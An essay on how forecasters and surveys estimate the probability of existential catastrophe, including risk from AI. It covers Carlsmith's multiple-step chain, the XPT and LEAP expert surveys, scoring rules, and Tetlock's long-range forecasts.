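In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the forecast a standard example of what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone makes almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

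One surprising result doesn't refute a forecast of 2%. A better criticism is that the forecaster should judge each stage as if the earlier ones had already been passed. A candidate who has survived four stages that were supposed to eliminate him is probably much stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Similarly, in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the safeguards have turned out to be worse than most people hoped. Someone who judges Carlsmith's fifth step with today's world in mind will set its probability too low.

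People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. If six steps are each really 98% likely, the combined probability is 89%, but a cautious person who writes 85% for each gets 38%. A chain also describes only one route to catastrophe, so the probability of any others, such as deliberate misuse of AI, has to be added.

There is also evidence of the opposite mistake. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the combination can't be more probable than the break alone. The invasion made the story easier to believe. Someone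 who judges a vivid story of catastrophe as a whole is liable to make the same error, and dividing the story into steps helps them notice how much has to happen.

Listing the ways something could happen can also inflate the total, because people who consider them one by one tend to give a higher total than people who consider them all at once. Any bias in Carlsmith's chain, where every step has to happen, would therefore probably make the risk look smaller, while any bias in Ord's table, where one hazard is enough, would probably make it look larger. An analyst can also turn one form into the other. If civilisation survives only when six safeguards all hold, each with a probability of 90%, multiplying those probabilities gives a 53% chance of survival and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

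This does not imply any general correction. A sensible precaution is to estimate the total both ways and, if the answers differ, look for the step that causes the difference.

### When the average and the middle value part

Carlsmith gave one probability for each step. Suppose instead that a catastrophe requires three steps, and an analyst thinks each is equally likely to have a probability of 90%, 9% or 0.9%. Multiplying the three probabilities in each of the 27 possible combinations gives 27 results. The middle result, or *median*, is 0.07%, which comes from putting all three steps at 9%. The average, or *mean*, is 3.7%, about fifty times higher. Nearly three quarters of that average comes from the single combination in which all three steps are at 90%.

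Both the mean and the median correctly describe her beliefs. If she had to bet, she should use the mean, because her credence in the catastrophe has to account for the possibility that all the steps are easy. The median is only the midpoint, with half of the combinations giving less than 0.07% and half giving more. Two analysts with the same beliefs could therefore publish estimates fifty times apart if one reported the mean and the other the median.

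So far the example assumes that her doubts about the three steps are unrelated. But they may share a source, such as doubt about whether governments are competent, in which case all three probabilities would be high, middling or low together. The median would still be 0.07%, but the mean would rise to 24%. For man-made risks, this may matter more than any individual number in the chain, since the same governments and companies appear at nearly every step. If the doubts are unrelated, multiplying the three highest values together and the three lowest together gives a misleadingly wide range because, as Beard and colleagues point out, several extreme values rarely occur at once.

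Medians cause a further problem when a survey asks about the steps separately. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a technology will arrive as 10%, 50% and 90%, and the probability that it would then lead to disaster as 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, which multiply to 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues say this can happen with AI, since surveys often ask separately when it will arrive and what it will do.

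### Two official-style assessments

Governments and public bodies face the same difficulties when they assess different kinds of hazard together. In 2022 the United States Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years, with expert estimates of both likelihood and consequences. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It covers supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. Long physical records show how often volcanoes erupt and asteroids strike. Climate scientists have detailed models, but they did not design them to estimate the probability of collapse. Assessors have to rely far more on judgement for nuclear war and AI.

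RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It takes less evidence to tell whether a risk is rising or falling than to estimate its size. We can know that a third large nuclear arsenal makes war more dangerous without knowing whether the annual probability was 0.02% or 0.5% to begin with.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which presented its findings in October 2026, measures all threats in *disability-adjusted life-years*, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission compares each threat's expected losses from 2025 to 2100 in a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario. For example, if tobacco would cause three billion DALYs in the worst scenario and one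 billion in the best, it would score two billion. The score measures how much policy could change the losses, so even a certain loss would score zero if nobody could prevent it.

The commission arranges the threats in a pyramid. One group contains threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, and another contains those that it forecasts will each cause the loss of more than a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview with the commission's co-chair before publication, puts 16 factors and high blood pressure above a billion DALYs. They include pandemics, climate change and war, as well as tobacco, obesity, poor education and antibiotic-resistant infections.

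These two groups require different evidence. A forecaster of tobacco deaths can use decades of death records and knows roughly how much smoking shortens a life. Saying that a threat has the *potential* to cause extinction requires only a believable route, with no probability attached, but putting both groups on one scale would require that probability. If everyone now alive died, the loss would be very roughly 330 billion DALYs, at about forty years each. A 0.03% chance of that would count as 100 million DALYs, well below the billion mark, and a 3% chance as ten billion, well above it. Separating the extinction threats from the rest is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't settle how a health minister should weigh them against tobacco.

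### When one figure is worth having

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give any probability of extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a *failure-mode analysis*, which traces the ways a system could fail and the barriers that could stop each failure. They accept that a single figure can be informative if its author makes clear the period, the kind of AI use assumed, the evidence and the exact outcome. Without these, they argue, readers may not notice that two precise numbers estimate different things. Carlsmith's 5% meets this standard fairly well. Ord's 1 in 10 has a clear period but a less clear outcome. It also covers about fifty more years than Carlsmith's, so we can't tell from the two numbers alone whether the two men disagreed.

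Sienicki and Sienicki also include a term that chains of steps tend to omit. In their sum, the probability of an existential outcome from AI is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe times the probability that humanity never recovers from it, plus the probability of reaching an existential outcome without any catastrophe. The last term covers cases where people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take back control. An analyst who omits this term assumes that its probability is zero.

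The middle part of the sum is easy to misread. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, made up of 8% for ones that people would recover from and 2% for ones that they wouldn't. New safeguards cut the first figure to 2% and the second to 1%. The risk of permanent loss has halved, but the share of catastrophes that are permanent has risen from a fifth to a third, because the safeguards reduced the risk of milder ones more. Someone who tracked only the chance of recovery would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had made things worse.

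Experiments can estimate the probabilities of some steps in such a model. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. Researchers can repeat these tests and count the failures, so they can discover when an estimate is wrong. But a test on today's AI systems may not apply to more capable ones, and the recovery of one city's power supply is weak evidence of how the world would recover if every city lost power.

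Tests could therefore narrow the estimate for something like Carlsmith's fourth step, at least for systems that already exist. They could do much less for the fifth, because a laboratory can't stage the permanent defeat of humanity, so the analyst has to ask for somebody's opinion on steps like that one. Yet changing the fifth step alone from 40% to 4% would cut his total from about 5% to 0.5%.

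## What numbers do experts give, and how stable are they?

Carlsmith supplied his own opinion at every step. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast, instead collected forecasts from a large group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record on short-range questions such as who will win a foreign election. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

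Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, described its design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next the organisers mixed the two groups in the same teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their figures at every stage, and wrote more than five million words in doing so.

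It is hard to make people care today about a prize for being right in 2100, so the institute set money aside to reward accuracy only on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For the long-range questions, it rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. This method has some experimental support. The institute's researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-range questions. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. In the tournament, participants also voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

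The published risk figures are mainly beliefs that participants stated without being paid for accuracy. Payment might not have made them much more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that forecasters have little reason to refine their answers when the probabilities are this low. Under one common scoring rule, the penalty when an event fails to happen is the square of the stated probability. If AI has not killed everyone by 2100, someone who said 3% would lose 0.0009 points out of a possible 1, and someone who said 0.4% would lose 0.000016.

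The table gives the medians for events by 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in that hazard.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| The same, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
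| Extinction from natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | almost the same |

If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, the expert thinks about 30% of global catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecaster about 11%. The expert's probability of extinction is six times the superforecaster's because the expert thinks a catastrophe is roughly twice as likely to happen, and nearly three times as likely to kill everybody if it does.

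The two groups agreed about natural extinction, for which there is a long record, but diverged on hazards with a short record or none. Karger had thought beforehand that experts might be more worried than superforecasters about everything, but the agreement on natural extinction counts against that.

Even the ranking of hazards varies between sources. The superforecasters' median for extinction through engineered pathogens was 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics was about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war. His estimates cover existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and run until about 2120, but those differences seem too small to explain the reversal.

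### Four months of argument

The institute hoped that debate would bring the groups together. On extinction caused by AI, the specialists' estimate fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. A calculation of expected deaths would therefore still depend heavily on which group's estimate was used.

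Karger advised against reading much into even this change, since news about AI safety during the tournament may have contributed to it. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the people who gave the 3% figure may not be quite the same as those who gave the 6%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They found this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already think when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

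Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalled an unproductive exchange in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. A participant commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the reasoning behind the original forecast had faded from memory. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects.

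The institute therefore tried again with 22 people in two opposed groups. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours each, they largely understood one another's arguments but had barely changed their estimates. The researchers also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might resolve the disagreement. Based on how participants said they would react, learning the answer to the best question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

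The same two groups agreed much more closely about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would wipe out humanity or at least halve the population and make life much worse. This covers more than extinction, so the figures are not exactly comparable with those for 2100. But they suggest that many of the sceptics expected the danger to arrive later and were not confident that people would avoid it.

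The tournament also did not show which group to believe. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks for every hazard, but this may not favour the superforecasters, because someone who gives low estimates and assumes that others do too will predict well if most people's estimates are low. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 short-range questions and found that the two groups did about equally well overall (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Karger also warned against choosing a midpoint between the groups' estimates, because the truth may lie outside the range of both.

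### What a median hides

Individual forecasters disagreed more than the medians suggest. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero estimate. The AI specialists' estimates, apart from two outliers, ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The middle 90% of non-zero estimates from both groups combined still ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

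Estimates varied even more for shorter periods. The blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts' answers for the next few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

The lowest of these estimates is hard to justify. Suppose a forecaster has an excellent argument that AI cannot kill everyone by 2030, but allows a one in a thousand chance that it contains a mistake. If the risk would be 1% if the argument is mistaken, her estimate should be at least 1 in 100,000, a million times higher than 1 in 100 billion. People who give such tiny figures have probably reported how strong their argument looks and forgotten to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

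The report's confidence intervals can also mislead. For total extinction risk, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval was only about twice the lower end. That interval measures how precisely the tournament estimated the *median opinion* of superforecasters. With enough respondents, it would shrink to almost nothing even if none of them knew anything about extinction.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Karger suggests that a general belief about how fragile the world is may explain this. He does not consider it a fault, since a society that handles one danger badly may well handle others badly. But a specialist's estimate of the danger from AI may then depend a good deal on that general belief, and not only on knowledge of AI.

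### Newer surveys, different events

In a later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Like the 2022 tournament, the survey defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Respondents gave separate answers for a scenario in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and for one in which it progresses so fast that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

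The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe of that size at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The median for a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 in the rapid case was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

Both figures for AI by 2100 are below the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament. Different people answered, and the question now specified a scenario, so the lower figures may not mean that experts have become less worried. The difference between 2% and 10% shows how much an estimate depends on what the respondent assumes about the next few years. Two experts who agree about the danger in each scenario could give figures that differ several-fold because one expects faster progress.

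Respondents to the same survey also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters think AI will probably cause harm on this scale, but they doubt that accidents and attacks will grow into something that kills a large part of humanity.

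In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

The 25% covers a different event from the tournament's 6%. A future in which eight billion people live comfortably under machines they can never overrule would count as disempowerment but not as extinction. Respondents also interpreted the wording differently. One put extinction below 10% but gave disempowerment a significant chance, adding that the result might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind were around. The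 25% is therefore the median of answers to several slightly different questions.

### Who ends up in the sample?

The larger problem with the summit's figure is that the attendees were self-selected, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it. If, for example, 100 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 25% and the other 900 put it at 1%, the median estimate is 1%. But if half of the first group and one in a hundred of the second go to work on safety, the safety field will contain 50 people who say 25% and nine who say 1%, so its median will be 25%.

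The 50 may still be right. They might have studied the question most carefully and changed jobs because of what they learned, or they might have been worried to begin with, and a survey of them cannot distinguish between these explanations. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards concern. A critic objected that the organisers had also invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook, and had circulated essays promoting some of its priorities. The organisers accepted that this had some effect but thought it smaller than the critic did.

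The 2022 tournament had a milder form of the same problem. Karger calls its experts a convenience sample, people the organisers could reach who were willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. The tournament also counted graduate students as experts, and they made up eight of its 14 specialists in biological risk. Participants who studied existential risk in general gave the highest median probability of extinction caused by AI, 4.75%.

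Selection can also bias the estimates the other way. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend fifty hours forecasting one. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions would be no fun. Their absence would have raised the superforecasters' median. Nobody can correct for all these effects, because we don't know what the people who stayed away would have answered.

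### One in twenty, or one in fifteen million?

The tournament's original report, Karger (2023), *Forecasting existential risks*, also describes a side experiment in which the institute surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither experts nor superforecasters. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Karger's first thought was that the institute might as well have asked random people on the internet, because both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

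The researchers then went back to the same group and asked the question in a different form. They showed respondents ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

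The first of these answers, 5% or 1 in 20, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. If we treat both as betting odds, in the way Ramsey and de Finetti proposed, the typical respondent would value a million-dollar prize that depended on extinction at $50,000 under one form of the question and about seven cents under the other. Many of these people probably had no settled credence to report, but thought extinction unlikely and looked for a number that seemed small next to the numbers in front of them.

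Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the smallest examples, and several respondents then chose the lowest probability listed. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have been using the lowest option to mean "very unlikely".

The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which had the greater effect. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is better. Both groups in the tournament put the probability of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's second figure of 1 in 15 million for extinction from *every* cause. Someone who accepts the evidence on natural hazards can't also accept the public's second figure.

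Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the probability that a given American will die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, but researchers can repeat the test with thousands of people and many causes of death to find out which form of question gives the most accurate answers. The findings may not apply to extinction, which has no record of past cases.

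By September 2024, when Rodriguez and Harris published the interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. The effect is likely to be smaller for them, because superforecasters work with probabilities constantly and most of the experts had already thought about these risks. But even a factor of 750, rather than 750,000, would reduce the superforecasters' 1% for extinction to 1 in 75,000. Until somebody runs the test, we won't know how much error the institute's question format introduced into the headline figures.

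### "More than 10%"

In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math* for the newsletter Not-Ship, called this "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody has measured or calculated anything, so the percentage only lends authority to a wild claim and distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

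The claim is more definite than she allows. It specifies an event, the death of everyone, and a period of ten years, which is clearer than Rees was. We can also learn something by comparing it with other forecasts. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will have killed more than 10% of humanity by 2050, and the median LEAP expert gave that only a 5% chance even if progress is rapid. So the researcher thinks that outcome at least twice as likely as the typical expert on the panel does.

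Readers learn little more from ">10%", which fits both a belief of 11% and a belief of 95%, even though the two would call for very different behaviour. The quoted sentences also contain no steps that a critic could examine, unlike Carlsmith's chain. The researcher may well have seen systems and test results that outsiders have not, but readers cannot get that knowledge from a bare percentage. Shendruk is right that readers are being asked to trust the source rather than the method.

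The claim that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's is too strong. The public's estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 2%, close to the specialists' 3%, but people can give similar numbers after very different amounts of thought. The public's figure fell to 1 in 30 million when the question changed, and nobody yet knows whether the specialists' figure would also fall sharply.

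Shendruk also dismisses combining experts' answers as turning many baseless numbers into a single baseless one. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person and cancel out, but not errors that everyone shares. People who have read the same few books and attended the same meetings are likely to share some errors, so the summit's 59 answers provide far less information than 59 independent opinions would.

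Even a clearly stated figure can change when someone else repeats it. Shendruk quotes the researcher correctly, then restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which cuts the period from ten years to about four. People can also use similar figures to convey different messages. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said that she had to be an optimist, and put it at about 15%. Khan meant this as reassurance, although her number may well have been higher than the "more than 10%" that the researcher gave as a warning.

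## Can a forecast about 2100 ever be checked?

We can't tell from one outcome whether Khan's 15% was a good estimate. The same is true when a weather forecaster gives a 15% chance of rain tomorrow. Rain wouldn't prove her wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But she makes a new forecast every day, so after a few years we can count how often it rained on the days she said 15%. If it rained on about 15% of them, and her other figures match in the same way, she is *calibrated*.

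Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster says 50% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 25 of them. She says 10% on the other 50, and it rains on five. She is also calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful because they separate the wetter days from the drier ones.

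A *scoring rule* such as the *Brier score* rewards both skills. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Over the hundred days, the person who always says 30% averages 0.21 and the better forecaster averages 0.17.

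The Brier score is also *proper*, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If someone believes 30% but says 50% to seem cautious, her score will be 0.25 whatever happens, whereas she would expect an honest answer to score 0.21 on average. Another proper rule, the *logarithmic score*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises forecasters much more heavily for dismissing something that then occurs. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 6.9, whereas their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. A forecast of zero would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty.

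### One century, one result

Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, and the scores would then reveal very little about which forecast was right. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 6% and the median superforecaster 1%, so survival had a probability of 94% on the first view and 99% on the second. Survival would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure by 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would raise their credence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to 51.3%.

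The odds would reach 20 to 1 only if humanity survived 58 such periods in a row, with the same risk in each, which would take more than four thousand years. Extinction would be much better evidence, at 6 to 1 in favour of the experts, but nobody would be left to use it.

Very high estimates are easier to discredit than low ones. Survival to 2100 would be about 20 times as likely if the chance of catastrophe were 1% as it would be if the chance were 95%. Forecasters who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to choose a low number, since it will look good if anyone is left to check it.

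Forecasts of a catastrophe that leaves survivors are also hard to check, because the century supplies only one result, which is weak evidence for choosing between two moderate probabilities. The experts gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe, which many people would survive, and the superforecasters gave 9%. If the catastrophe happened, the result would favour the experts by only 2.2 to 1. If it didn't, the result would favour the superforecasters by 1.14 to 1.

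### Thirty-eight answers

We can still test the forecasters on other questions. By mid-2025 the tournament's organisers had answers to 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. They published the results that September in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The biggest surprises were in AI, and the table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

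| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

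The experts came closer on AI and the superforecasters on these two climate questions, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

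Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule's success on such questions is no guide to how well it predicts extinction. The no-change rule gives extinction a probability of zero, so its score would be perfect every year until extinction happened, and then infinitely bad.

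The AI results are more informative. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than anyone would get by waiting until 2100. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65 to 1. But that calculation treats the results as four separate surprises, when they probably all happened because AI improved faster than most people expected. The tests also measure what AI can do, and someone who badly underestimates that can still be right about whether AI will kill everyone.

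The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and compared the groups' views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This may partly be because 38 questions are too few to tell skill from lucky guessing. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the project that identified the first superforecasters, puts the number needed at around 100. Luck could easily have hidden a weak link between accuracy and views on extinction, though probably not a strong one.

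More answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### Twenty-five years later

Three years is still a short test for people forecasting most of a century. Old predictions could provide a longer one, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that vague wording often makes them difficult or impossible to judge. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that were precise enough to judge. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists for the probabilities of political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last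 of these forecasts could be checked in 2022.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored two sets of these forecasts. The first was about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test. The second, made only in 1997, was about 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation. The table gives average Brier scores, so lower is better. The last column in each half shows what someone would have scored by giving every case a probability equal to the rate at which such changes actually happened. Nobody could have known that rate beforehand.

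| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: known frequency | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: known frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts became less accurate with distance, but they still had some accuracy after 25 years. At that range, the nuclear experts had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters had given 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast. When Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves, they found that after a little over fifty years the border forecasts became no better than saying 50% every time, while the nuclear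 experts' forecasts remained better than that for a century. Each curve is based on only three points, so the longest extrapolations aren't very reliable.

This counts against the view that forecasting politics decades ahead is always worthless. In 1997, one forecaster explained that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Deutsch could reasonably call that a prediction from a good explanation. He could also point out that the bomb was already half a century old, so the experts had to judge who would acquire a known technology rather than what people would invent.

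The study is also small, with only 13participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, and the nuclear successes came from just three countries. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. They also had forecasters answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. On that scale, a 1% chance of extinction would have become 0% and a 6% chance would have become 10%. The forecasters' success is therefore no evidence about whether people can distinguish small probabilities from each other, which is what the dispute over extinction is about.

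The 1997 group also estimated the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts on proliferation gave 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts have the better scores. If somebody had used one before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average logarithmic score of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others. For the century to 2097, the experts gave 40% and the others 42%, so knowing who has the better record makes almost no difference to the forecast.

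Even a perfect record would leave the underlying risk uncertain. Tetlock and colleagues remark that the true annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 could have been 5%, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is about 28%, so avoiding one would have been lucky but not astonishing.

A long-range forecast can be checked now for consistency with the same person's shorter-range forecasts. If the annual risk is constant, someone who gives a border change a 20% chance within five years should give it a 67% chance within 25. Most forecasters in the study who started at 10% or more raised their figures by less than a constant risk implies. They may have stayed too close to their first answer, or they may have expected the danger to fade, which would be consistent. The proliferation experts, who forecast their own subject more accurately, also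 came closest to the constant-risk figures. Inconsistency is a warning sign, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong if they start from the wrong annual risk.

### Scoring people against each other

The tournament paid participants for predicting other people's long-range forecasts because nobody could pay them for being right. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) explains why this might produce honest work. A forecaster who expects another group to study a question carefully can best predict that group's answer by doing the same.

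The incentive works only if people trust one another to work carefully. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They can write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three choose it, so they could settle on zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always models the problem, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, their best choice is to do the modelling too.

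In the experiment on short-range questions, such as the oil price or the temperature in New York, people scored this way gave middle estimates as accurate as those of people paid for accuracy. The people paid for accuracy did slightly better when the researchers scored the whole range that each person considered likely. This difference matters here because a catastrophe lies at the far end of the range.

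A second experiment shows more clearly that agreement between forecasters does not guarantee accuracy. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many American lives various policies would save from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate of deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the actual toll had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

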